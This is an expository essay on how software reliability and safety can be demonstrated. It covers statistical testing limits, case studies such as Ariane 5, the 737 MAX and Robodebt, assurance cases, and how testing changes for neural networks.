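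The buyers must choose a row before the test begins. Suppose the testers plan for 299 conflicts, see one miss, and then continue to 473, hoping to see no more. A tool with a miss rate of exactly 1% would have two ways to pass, so its chance of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%.

### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose the tool misses 5 of 600 conflicts, or 0.83%. That is under the limit, but a tool with a true miss rate of 1.5% would do at least as well about 11% of the time. Testers should therefore calculate the highest miss rate compatible with the result and compare it with the limit. Here that rate is about 1.7% at 95% confidence, so the test hasn't shown that the tool meets its requirement.

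An overall result can also hide poor performance on one type of conflict. If 5% of the 299 conflicts involve a turn, the test contains about 15 of them. Even if the system catches all 15, the test rules out only miss rates above 18% for turning aircraft. To show that the 1% limit also holds for turning aircraft, buyers need 299 conflicts that involve turns.

The tool must also stay within its limit on false warnings, and engineers can easily improve one result at the expense of the other. If they make the tool warn whenever the projected distance falls below 6 nautical miles instead of 5, it will catch some more conflicts in which an aircraft turns slightly. But it will also warn about pairs that would have passed safely 5.5 nautical miles apart. A tool that warned about every pair would never miss a conflict, so the testers have to measure both rates on the same version with the same settings.

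They also need to say what the false-warning rate is a percentage of. If 20,000 pairs of aircraft pass through the airspace in a day and two are real conflicts, a tool that gives a false warning for 0.1% of pairs will give controllers 20 false warnings and two real ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that an alarm's effect on risk depends on both missed and false warnings, and on its human interface and the operators' training. Two tools with the same miss rate may therefore not be equally safe.

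If a tool must pass every test, adding requirements doesn't make a bad tool more likely to pass. A tool that breaks one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But a good tool becomes more likely to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five.

### Why testing can't show very high reliability

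A 1% limit is modest. Littlewood and Strigini give much stricter examples, including the requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The size of a fleet justifies such a strict limit. Even at that rate, a critical system installed on 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years of flying, and each aircraft has many such systems.

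In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before its first failure, so engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years to see it fail. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to about 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

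Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered two ways around this. One is to fix each fault as it appears and use the trend to predict the reliability of the latest version. They used data from an earlier experiment in which a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach one failure in a billion hours, even if the program handled only one input a minute. Finding the last of these faults would take about 22 billion test inputs. Running them at 1,000 times normal speed would take 42 years. For five other programs in the experiment, the testing time ranged from 19 to 66 years.

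Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, the average time to the next failure reached 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds. Nearly 12 times as much testing made the average less than four times as long. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

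The other way around the problem is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two of them are wrong. If the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. This figure is calculated by multiplying the versions' failure rates, which are much easier to measure, so it doesn't require 100 million hours of testing.

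But the multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and programmers tend to go wrong on the same difficult inputs. For example, suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, each version fails on 10% of those, and no version fails on anything else. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, two given versions would fail together once in a million inputs, but they do so once in 10,000. To rule this out, engineers would have to measure how often versions fail together. Butler and Finelli show that this joint failure rate must be as low as the limit for the whole system, so measuring it is as hard as the original problem.

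Testing is still useful for critical systems. Strigini and Littlewood describe a fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch and had more than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a failure on each mission. A test of 299 realistic missions would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing it.

### What a failure-free period predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what somebody should expect from a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. They begin with an observer who has no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After the failure-free period, the probability that the program survives another *t* hours is

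*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000 without one. Its chance of running for another 10,000 hours without a failure is 1 in 11, or 9%.

A real observer usually knows something about the program beforehand, so the calculation was repeated with other starting beliefs. Suppose engineers want to conclude, after a test of 1,000 hours, that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours. In one example, they would have to believe before the test that the chance was already 46%, and in another, nearly 50%. Nearly all their confidence therefore comes from what they already believed, not from the test.

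A good track record gives only limited confidence in the next program. Suppose a company's development method has produced *n* sufficiently reliable programs in *n* attempts, and nobody had any opinion of the method beforehand. The probability that the next program will also be reliable enough is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so there is still about an 8% chance that the next program will not be reliable enough. The calculation also assumes that the new program resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that resemblance.

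Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed their argument about 20 years after first submitting it and found its basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made it possible to simulate far more testing, but engineers then had to trust the test equipment and the test oracle much more. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of one planned British reactor was allowed only one failure in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the equivalent figure two decades earlier.

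They also corrected the common misreading that they had set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can show, often given as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. A protection system with a few lines of code allows much stronger claims than the network of programs behind air traffic control.

### Does deterministic software fail at random?

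All these calculations use probabilities, but the conflict-warning tool is deterministic. If it misses the pair flying side by side in the earlier example, it will miss that pair every time. Some engineers therefore reject the idea that software has a failure rate.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) make this case in detail in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Hardware wears out, corrodes and varies from one item to the next, but software does none of these things. They object particularly to the assumption that a program has the same chance of success each time it runs. One of their examples is a program that counts its own runs and gives a wrong result when the counter overflows. It works 65,535 times and then fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.

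Industry standards differ on this too. The general standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing and has an annex with sample sizes like those in the table above. The aviation standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements made during development, because available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

Strigini and Littlewood reply that the randomness lies in the inputs. The program's response to each input is fixed, but nobody knows beforehand which inputs will cause a failure or when those inputs will arrive. Suppose the tool always misses conflicts between aircraft with equal velocities and catches all others. If 0.3% of conflicts are of this kind, the tool misses 0.3% of conflicts, and this rate depends on both the program and the traffic. Butler and Finelli reason the same way, although they are just as doubtful about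 testing for very high reliability.

The reply seems right about the general objection. A coin also follows fixed physical laws, and people can still estimate how often it lands heads. But the reply doesn't justify every calculation. In the leap-year example, 35,040 consecutive hours are not 35,040 independent tests, because none of them falls on 29 February. Testers who picked dates at random from a full four-year cycle would need about 4,400 dates for a 95% chance of including 29 February. They could simulate that many quickly, but a reviewer who asked how the program handles leap years would find the fault sooner.

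Daniels and Tudor accept that the success rate may be constant for some programs, such as a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between runs. The conflict-warning tool is similar, since it is supposed to store only each aircraft's previous position.

They prefer formal proof and better requirements to failure statistics. Their evidence includes nearly 30 years of airline service in which, they say, no passenger jet was destroyed because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements. That record is impressive, but citing it is itself a statistical argument from a failure-free period. Because the record covers many different programs, it is better evidence about the standard in general than about any new program. One of the two works for D-RisQ, which sells a formal-methods tool that they recommend on the basis of an industrial trial.

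Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that critics of failure statistics disagreed among themselves about whether existing certification practices were good enough. They argued that settling this requires an argument about which practices make accidents sufficiently rare, which is a question about probability.

### Three assumptions behind the numbers

The figure of 299 conflicts depends on independence, a stable operational profile and a perfect oracle. Testers can partly check each of these assumptions, and can sometimes calculate the effect when one does not hold.

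**Independence.** The tool recalculates every six seconds, so it examines the same approaching pair about 20 times in two minutes. If it handles the pair correctly once, it will probably do so again six seconds later. The testers should therefore count the whole encounter as one test. Strigini and Littlewood warn that when test results are positively correlated, testers who treat them as independent will underestimate the failure rate.

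Altered recordings cause a similar problem. Suppose the testers make 300 conflicts by altering each of 30 recordings in ten slightly different ways. In the worst case, all ten versions of a recording succeed or fail together, so the 300 conflicts amount to only 30 tests. A perfect score would then rule out only miss rates above 9.5%.

Independence can also fail over long periods. Daniels and Tudor point out that a million copies of a program running for an hour each do not show that one copy will run for two hours. If the conflict-warning tool slowly filled the computer's memory, a test that restarted it before every conflict would not reveal the problem. Engineers need some long runs as well as many short ones.

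**A stable operational profile.** An earlier section showed how a different share of turning aircraft can push the tool over its limit. Small mistakes in the profile matter more when the limit is strict. Suppose the testers leave out a rare situation that makes up 0.1% of real conflicts, and the tool misses every one of them. Its true miss rate is then about 0.1 percentage points higher than they think. That may be a minor error against a limit of 1%, but it would make a claim of one miss in a million wrong by a factor of about 1,000.

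The program must also stay the same during the test, because engineers who repair a fault may introduce another. Strigini and Littlewood describe a cautious rule from the nuclear industry, under which any change creates a new program and the count of failure-free tests restarts from zero.

**A perfect oracle.** If the oracle recognises only a share *O* of the tool's misses, the testers see a miss rate of *Op* instead of *p*. Strigini and Littlewood correct for this by putting *Op* into the formula:

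*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *Op*).

If the oracle detects only 80% of misses, the number of conflicts needed rises from 299 to 373, and if it detects half, the number rises to 598. Adding conflicts compensates for missed detections only if the oracle has some chance of detecting each kind of miss. An oracle that relies on the same faulty radar feed as the tool can't detect any miss caused by a wrong altitude, however many conflicts are tested.

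### Combining tests with confidence that a program is fault-free

By the time the statistical test begins, engineers have usually read the code, run the boundary tests and perhaps proved part of the program correct. The formula for 299 conflicts includes none of this evidence.

The reactor at the Sizewell B nuclear power station has two protection systems, one of them controlled by software. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, the software was originally meant to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. After a review of the whole plant, they found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because they could rely more on the simpler hardware system. Regulators accepted that figure based on the development process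 and analysis of the code. Later statistical tests supported the figure with high confidence, but nobody had stated how confident the experts were when they accepted it.

Bishop and colleagues propose a way to make such judgements explicit. An expert states one belief, such as "I am 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000", and the method fills in the rest with the most pessimistic beliefs that fit the statement. This spares the expert from describing their beliefs in full, which most people find very hard.

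Without any tests, 99% confidence that a program fails on at most 1 in 2,000 demands is almost useless. In the most pessimistic case consistent with that claim, there is a 99% probability that the failure rate is exactly 1 in 2,000 and a 1% probability that the program always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 1 in 95. But a program that always fails can't pass a single test, so even a few successes greatly reduce that chance. After 50 demands without a failure, it drops to about 1 in 1,700.

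However, it cannot fall below 1 in 2,000, no matter how many tests the program passes, because the pessimistic reading assigns no probability to any lower rate. To get a lower figure, the expert has to say how likely the program is to have no faults.

The conflict-warning tool as a whole, for example, can't be perfect, because aircraft sometimes turn, but its program might carry out the specified calculation without any fault. Suppose an expert is 90% confident that the program is free of faults and won't say anything about the other 10%. Testers then compare the program with a trusted oracle on 1,000 realistic conflicts and find no disagreement.

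If the program does have a fault that affects a share *z* of conflicts, it had a (1 − *z*)¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing. The probability that it gets the next conflict wrong is therefore

0.1 × *z*(1 − *z*)¹⁰⁰⁰ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *z*)¹⁰⁰⁰).

The expert hasn't given a value for *z*, so the method uses whichever value makes the result worst.

| Share of conflicts the fault affects | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | Chance of an error on the next conflict |
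|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | About 1 in 21 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | About 1 in 25,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | About 1 in 110,000 |

A common fault would almost certainly have appeared in the tests, and a very rare one is unlikely to affect the next conflict. The worst case is a failure rate between these, close to 1 in 1,000, which gives a probability of about 0.00004 that the system fails in the next conflict. An observer who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would get about 0.001 from the same tests, 25 times higher.

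The result depends heavily on the expert's confidence that the program is fault-free. If that confidence is 50% instead of 90%, the worst case rises to about 1 in 3,600. Bishop and colleagues also warn against using the figure for the next demand to predict results over a long series of demands, because a different value of *z* would then give the worst case.

The probability that a system has no faults is especially useful for predicting whether it will run for a long period without failing. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, consider a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime. Even if testing could somehow show that a critical system fails only once in 10 million flights, the chance of completing all 3.6 million flights without a failure would be 70%. If engineers are instead 90% sure that the system has no dangerous faults,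 the chance is at least 90%, however many flights there are.

It is hard to say when such confidence is justified. Bertolino and Strigini consider 90% confidence plausible for a very simple, thoroughly checked program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a fixed limit. They also consider it plausible for a narrower claim that has been formally proved, such as that a program never gets stuck in one particular way. Ideally, the figure would come from records of how often similar programs, checked by similar methods, later turned out to have faults. In 1998 Bertolino and Strigini wrote that nobody was collecting suitable records, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini made the same complaint about formal proofs. By the earlier rule for track records, a supplier with no other evidence would need eight similar programs, all fault-free, to justify 90%.

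## Why do deterministic systems that pass the checks still cause harm?

A program with no coding faults can still cause harm if people use it in conditions its designers didn't expect, or if its specification describes the wrong behavior. Official investigators have traced several disasters to such causes. In the three cases below, the software mostly did what its designers had specified, and people had already checked much of it.

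### Ariane 5, 1996

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, less than 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. It had no crew, but the explosion destroyed the four research satellites on board. ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996) estimates that the failure cost 288 million European currency units, the forerunner of the euro.

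The rocket measured its movements with an inertial reference system, a unit that contains motion sensors and a computer. It carried two, with identical hardware and software, in case one broke. The design came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Furniss, a journalist at FlightGlobal, reports that it had flown on 57 successful launches there. By the formula for tests without a failure, 57 successes rule out a failure rate above about 5% per launch at 95% confidence, but only for launches like those of Ariane 4.

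*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, describes a software function that aligned the sensors before launch. It had no use after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds, because engineers on earlier Ariane rockets had wanted to be able to restart a countdown quickly after a late interruption. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the project kept it, presumably because people were reluctant to change software that worked.

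During those 40 seconds, the function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. The specification required the computer to report any such error and then shut down. The backup unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

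The engineers had examined every operation that could cause this kind of error, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they believed the values would stay well within range. That was true for Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to check this belief.

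The supplier tested the unit rigorously for the physical conditions of flight, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and flight path. The project partners had agreed to leave the flight path out of the unit's specification, so testers working from it had no reason to include the flight path. Engineers also simulated many complete flights, but with a software model in place of the real units. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered them already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual flight path and reproduced the failure.

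The clearest failure here among the conditions for the three checks is that the test data didn't resemble operation. The board blamed specification and design errors in the software, but the computer scientist Gérard Le Lann, in comments on the University of Bielefeld's website, calls the underlying mistake a failure to capture requirements, because nobody had established that Ariane 5 didn't need the alignment function after lift-off. Le Lann seems right about the origin, since no programmer could have learned this from the code. The board recommended switching the function off at lift-off and including flight-path data in specifications and test requirements, which covers both views.

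The board also recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates. When NATS's flight-plan system shut itself down in 2023, the shutdown protected controllers from wrong data and staff could enter plans by hand, but a rocket without guidance is lost within seconds. The National Research Council notes that a component's designer can't decide in isolation whether it should shut down or keep running in a degraded state, because the right choice depends on how the other components respond.

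### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. It took this angle from a single sensor.

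On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots brought it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the two sensors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by 59 degrees, and the crash killed 157 people.

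Boeing had analysed this hazard. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes how pilots in a simulator dealt with an MCAS that activated when it shouldn't. Boeing rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing based the rating on the assumption, consistent with official guidance, that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it immediately. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the assumed response time as three seconds.

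In the simulator, Boeing moved the tail directly and didn't simulate a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the false sensor reading that moved the tail also triggered the stall warning that shakes the control column, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Dana Schulze of the NTSB told HeraldNet that years of research had shown that pilots may not respond as intended when several alarms go off at once.

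On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew coped with the same faulty reading. The captain eventually switched off the electric control of the tail, and the pilots adjusted it by hand for the rest of the flight. So Boeing's assumption wasn't absurd, but the safety of the design depended on almost every crew responding correctly and quickly.

MCAS responded to a high reading as its designers intended, so an ordinary check of the program against its specification would not have exposed the problem. The requirement itself was flawed because it depended on a false assumption about pilots. FAA (2021) lists MCAS's single sensor and repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft. According to AIN (2019), Indonesian investigators found that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were incorrect, so another manufacturer using those guidelines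 could have made the same mistake.

### Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

Australia pays welfare benefits by the fortnight, and people who earn more in a fortnight receive less. Its tax office usually knows only what a person earned over a longer period, often a year. From 2015, in a scheme later called Robodebt, the government compared the tax records with the welfare records. If they disagreed and the person didn't supply details such as payslips, the system divided the annual income by 26 and calculated a debt as if the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

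In an invented example with simplified rules, a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other 13 fortnights, she earns nothing and correctly receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100. The system averages her income over the whole year, which gives $1,000 in every fortnight and would reduce each payment by $450. It therefore calculates a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850, although she owes nothing.

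The calculation could be accurate. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the system's rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. But a person's entitlement by law depended on their income in each fortnight, which an annual average can't show. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The government conceded this only in November 2019, after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court.

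In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

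As with MCAS, the requirement didn't capture what mattered, but this time the false belief was about income. Whether testing caught the error would have depended on the test oracle. If testers had compared the program with a second program that also averaged income, both would have produced the same wrong debts. Comparing a few hundred debts with real payslips would have exposed the problem, although a lawyer would still have had to determine whether the government could claim a debt without payslips.

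### Reliability is not safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that people confuse reliability with safety. A reliable component consistently does what its specification requires, but safety depends on how all the components, including people, interact. An accident can therefore happen even when every component works as specified, and making the components more reliable won't prevent it.

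The National Research Council describes a car whose airbags inflated if the driver pressed the brake while the radio was on and somebody was operating a rear window. No part had to break for this to happen. Engineers found the problem by simulating the electronic design, before any cars had to be recalled.

Interactions can also go wrong because people understand the same words differently. Shaw retells an example that Leveson published in 1986, about a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. The computer was required to leave all "controlled variables" as they were if a fault occurred. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure in the reactor, but the programmers thought the term meant settings such as valve positions. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve that added catalyst. The program left the valve open, as the programmers had intended, and the reactor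 overheated.

Reliability engineers can reply that Leveson defines reliability too narrowly. If a failure is any departure from what the whole system ought to do, the overheated reactor was unreliable. The dispute is partly about words, but testers usually measure something narrower, such as the share of conflicts a warning tool misses, and a good result on that measure doesn't show that the whole system is safe.

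Her argument fits some accidents better than others. In Ariane 5, both inertial units worked until their software shut them down. In the two 737 MAX crashes, the sensor readings were wrong, so more reliable readings would have prevented those crashes. The design was still dangerous, because one wrong reading could start a sequence that many crews would struggle to stop. The National Research Council considers failures caused by a mismatch between a component and its surroundings far more common than those caused by simple coding errors, and often far more serious.

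### Hazard analysis on the conflict-warning tool

Leveson's own method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats people and machines as parts of one control system. For each action, analysts ask about four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the warnings that the conflict-warning tool gives, the answers might be:

| How a warning could be unsafe | Example | Possible requirement |
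|---|---|---|
| It doesn't come when the controller needs it | An aircraft turns towards another | A limit on missed conflicts |
| It comes when it shouldn't | Controllers learn to ignore frequent false warnings | A limit on false warnings, and regular checks on how controllers respond |
| It comes at the wrong time | The controller has only 25 seconds to act | A minimum notice period |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The warning disappears during a brief turn, so the controller thinks the danger has passed | The warning stays until the controller acknowledges it |

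The second row is easy to overlook because the tool's own results may look excellent. Suppose engineers raise the tool's warning distance from 5 to 6 nautical miles, as in the earlier example. The figures below are invented.

| | Warning below 5 nautical miles | Warning below 6 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflicts the tool misses | 1% | 0.5% |
| False warnings a day | 20 | 60 |
| Real warnings that controllers act on in time | 98% | 90% |
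| Real conflicts without a timely response to a warning | About 3% | About 10% |

The new version misses half as many conflicts, but controllers now respond to a smaller share of all conflicts because they have stopped trusting the warnings. A replay would show only the drop in missed conflicts, since nobody has to respond to the warnings. The buyers therefore need to set their limit for false warnings according to how controllers behave, and to measure this with controllers present.

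Removing one hazard can create another. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system, which reduces the danger of fire but can itself fail. If the tool's engineers hide repeated warnings to reduce false ones, they have to ask what happens when a repeated warning is real. They may have to redo the analysis whenever they change the design, and even skilled analysts can miss something.

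### Claims, arguments and evidence

Defenders of the three checks can reply that none of these cases counts against the checks, which were only meant to show that a system meets its requirements. A hazard analysis has to get those requirements right beforehand. An assurance case then sets out why the hazards lead to these requirements and why the test results show that the system meets them.

An assurance case has three kinds of content. Claims are statements that can be true or false. Evidence consists of observations, such as test results. Arguments explain why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one. For the conflict-warning tool, the main claim might be that in at least 97% of real conflicts, the controller receives a warning and acts on it in time. Two smaller claims would support it:

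| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tool warns about at least 99% of real conflicts | The three checks |
| Controllers act in time on at least 98% of those warnings | Trials with controllers, followed by records from operation |

At least 98% of 99% is just over 97%, so the main claim must be true if both smaller claims are. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be this strict eventually, because doubts are easy to miss in a step where the smaller claims only suggest the larger one. A broader claim, such as that the tool is safe enough to use, would also require evidence that the list of hazards is complete.

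The reply is right about Ariane 5 and Robodebt, where analysing the new flight path or the law could have produced the missing requirement. It is less convincing for MCAS, because Boeing did analyse the hazard before setting the safety requirements, and the mistake was in that analysis. According to Reuters, an international panel of regulators found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. Boeing could have stated its assumption about pilots openly in an assurance case, but somebody would still have had to question it.

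### When the case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was escaped fuel reaching a hot air duct. This danger had existed in the design for decades, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had produced a safety case (an assurance case about safety) for the aircraft only about a year earlier.

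*The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated preparing the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified.

Leveson raised a related objection in 2011, that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. This is confirmation bias. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

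Bloomfield and Rushby build some of this into Assurance 2.0. They ask engineers to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case, and to record how they dealt with each one. An undercutting defeater shows that evidence doesn't support its claim well enough, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An Ariane 5 reviewer could have raised an undercutting defeater against the inertial unit's successful launches, because they were all on Ariane 4, which gains horizontal velocity more slowly. The simulation done after the accident would have been a rebutting defeater if someone had run it before the launch.

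They also suggest writing a countercase, which argues that the system does not meet its main claim. Nobody can remove every doubt, so a case is good enough when its writers have looked for all credible doubts, examined those that remain, and made a deliberate decision about them. The Nimrod safety case clearly failed this standard because it left so many hazards open or unclassified.

Assurance 2.0 seems a real improvement, but a team that is sure its system is safe can still write weak defeaters that are easy to answer. The method works best when the people looking for defeaters have something to gain from finding them, or at least nothing to lose. Bloomfield and Rushby consider diligent outside reviewers a good defence against bias, but note that these reviewers usually get involved late and only occasionally.

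Bloomfield has since warned that automation could make the problem worse by producing coherent assurance cases that nobody understands. He proposes that decision makers write personal statements explaining what they understand about the system and what doubts remain. Organisations might also give reviewers a plausible but flawed case to see whether they notice the flaw. He describes this work as preliminary, but the flawed-case test is useful because its result is clear, and organisations could also use it with conventional safety cases.

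### Confidence in fitness for purpose

Software engineers often treat correctness as the goal, usually meaning that code matches its specification. Shaw wants them to aim instead for justified confidence that the software is fit for its purpose. For each project, they would choose the properties that matter, decide how much confidence each one needs, and look for the cheapest combination of methods that provides it. Sometimes detecting and repairing a problem costs less than preventing it.

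She would also replace the traditional specification with what she calls credentials. Each entry records a property, its value, how credible the value is, and where it came from. Credentials can be incomplete, and engineers can add or revise entries as they learn more. A few entries for the conflict-warning tool might be:

| Property | Value | Credibility | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed conflicts | At most 1% | 95% confidence needed | Requirement |
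| Missed conflicts | None in 299 | High | Replay |
| Path comparison matches its formula | Yes | High | Formal proof |
| Controllers act in time | At least 98% of warnings | Low | Expert judgement |

A traditional specification would probably omit the last entry, because it doesn't describe the program. It is clearly the weakest entry in this table, so the next round of testing should involve controllers rather than another 1,000 replayed conflicts, which would add confidence where the engineers already have plenty.

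Shaw says that developers who give up on full correctness take on a new duty to decide what level of correctness is good enough and to achieve it. For some software, that level will still be close to perfection. Shaw is anticipating the criticism that "fit for purpose" gives developers an excuse for poor work.

So far the proposal is only a framework. Engineers would need a catalogue that compares assurance techniques by cost, rigour and the properties they can check, which Shaw says does not exist. She also leaves open how to choose the best combination of techniques. Somebody still has to think of the right properties, which is hard because much of what users need has never been written down, and Shaw warns that people are notoriously bad at describing their requirements in full. A credential for Robodebt could have had an entry for whether each debt was lawful, with the 2014 legal advice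 as its source, but only if the people responsible for the scheme had been willing to include it.

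## What happens to the checks when behaviour is learned from data?

The conflict-warning tool projects each aircraft's path in a straight line, so it can miss conflicts when an aircraft turns. Its engineers might try to fix this by replacing the formula with a neural network trained on recorded flights, which could learn patterns such as where aircraft usually turn. A simple neural network is a program that multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, replaces negative sums with zero, and repeats this through several layers.

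In the new version of the tool, a network takes the positions, altitudes and velocities of two aircraft and outputs a score. The tool warns when the score is above a fixed value. A small network might have 13,000 weights, and a training program sets them rather than a person. The program starts with random weights, runs the network on past encounters, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the scores closer to the right answers.

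### Training data become part of the requirement

When the tool uses the formula, a wrong altitude in a radar message affects only the warnings about that aircraft at that time. Wrong altitudes in training data can change the weights, and the tool may then make mistakes months later about aircraft whose data are correct.

The labels matter at least as much. For each past encounter, somebody has to tell the training program whether a warning would have been right. Suppose the engineers label an encounter as a conflict only if the two aircraft came too close. When two aircraft are head-on, a controller nearly always turns one of them away in time, so almost every head-on pair in the recordings gets the label "no conflict". The trained network may then give head-on pairs a low score. Every position and altitude would still be correct, and the data could pass all the checks described earlier.

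As in a replay, the engineers have to estimate what would have happened without a controller. The method they use determines part of the requirement, so the people responsible for the requirement should also review the labels.

Experts disagree about what training data should look like. Wiesbrock wants the data to be complete and to match the statistics of the setting where people will use the system, because unbalanced data lead to systematic errors. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue in effect that a representative training set guarantees nothing, because training examples don't all have an equal influence on the weights. They would let developers add or repeat examples freely, and would judge only the finished model.

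Nessler and colleagues seem right about proportions. In the earlier example, 20,000 pairs of aircraft pass through the airspace each day and two are real conflicts. A network that never warned would be right about 99.99% of these pairs, so the engineers would want a much higher proportion of conflicts in the training data than in reality. But Wiesbrock's demand for completeness still makes sense, because if the training data contain no helicopters, nobody can say what the network will do when one appears.

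### Checking the code shows much less

The code that runs a neural network is short and nearly the same for every input. One or two test encounters can run every line, so statement coverage reaches 100% almost immediately, but it gives engineers no information about the 13,000 weights. Researchers have tried to adapt coverage to networks. One measure counts how many of a network's units become active during the tests, and another imitates MC/DC. Wiesbrock accepts that such measures can point to systematic errors, but says they don't address whether the system is good enough for its use.

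Tracing doesn't work well either. An engineer can point to the line of the old program that divides distance by time, but no particular weight in the network implements a numbered item in the specification. The file of weights is in one sense a perfect specification, because it defines exactly what to compute, but nobody can read its 13,000 numbers and deduce that controllers will be warned of conflicts in time.

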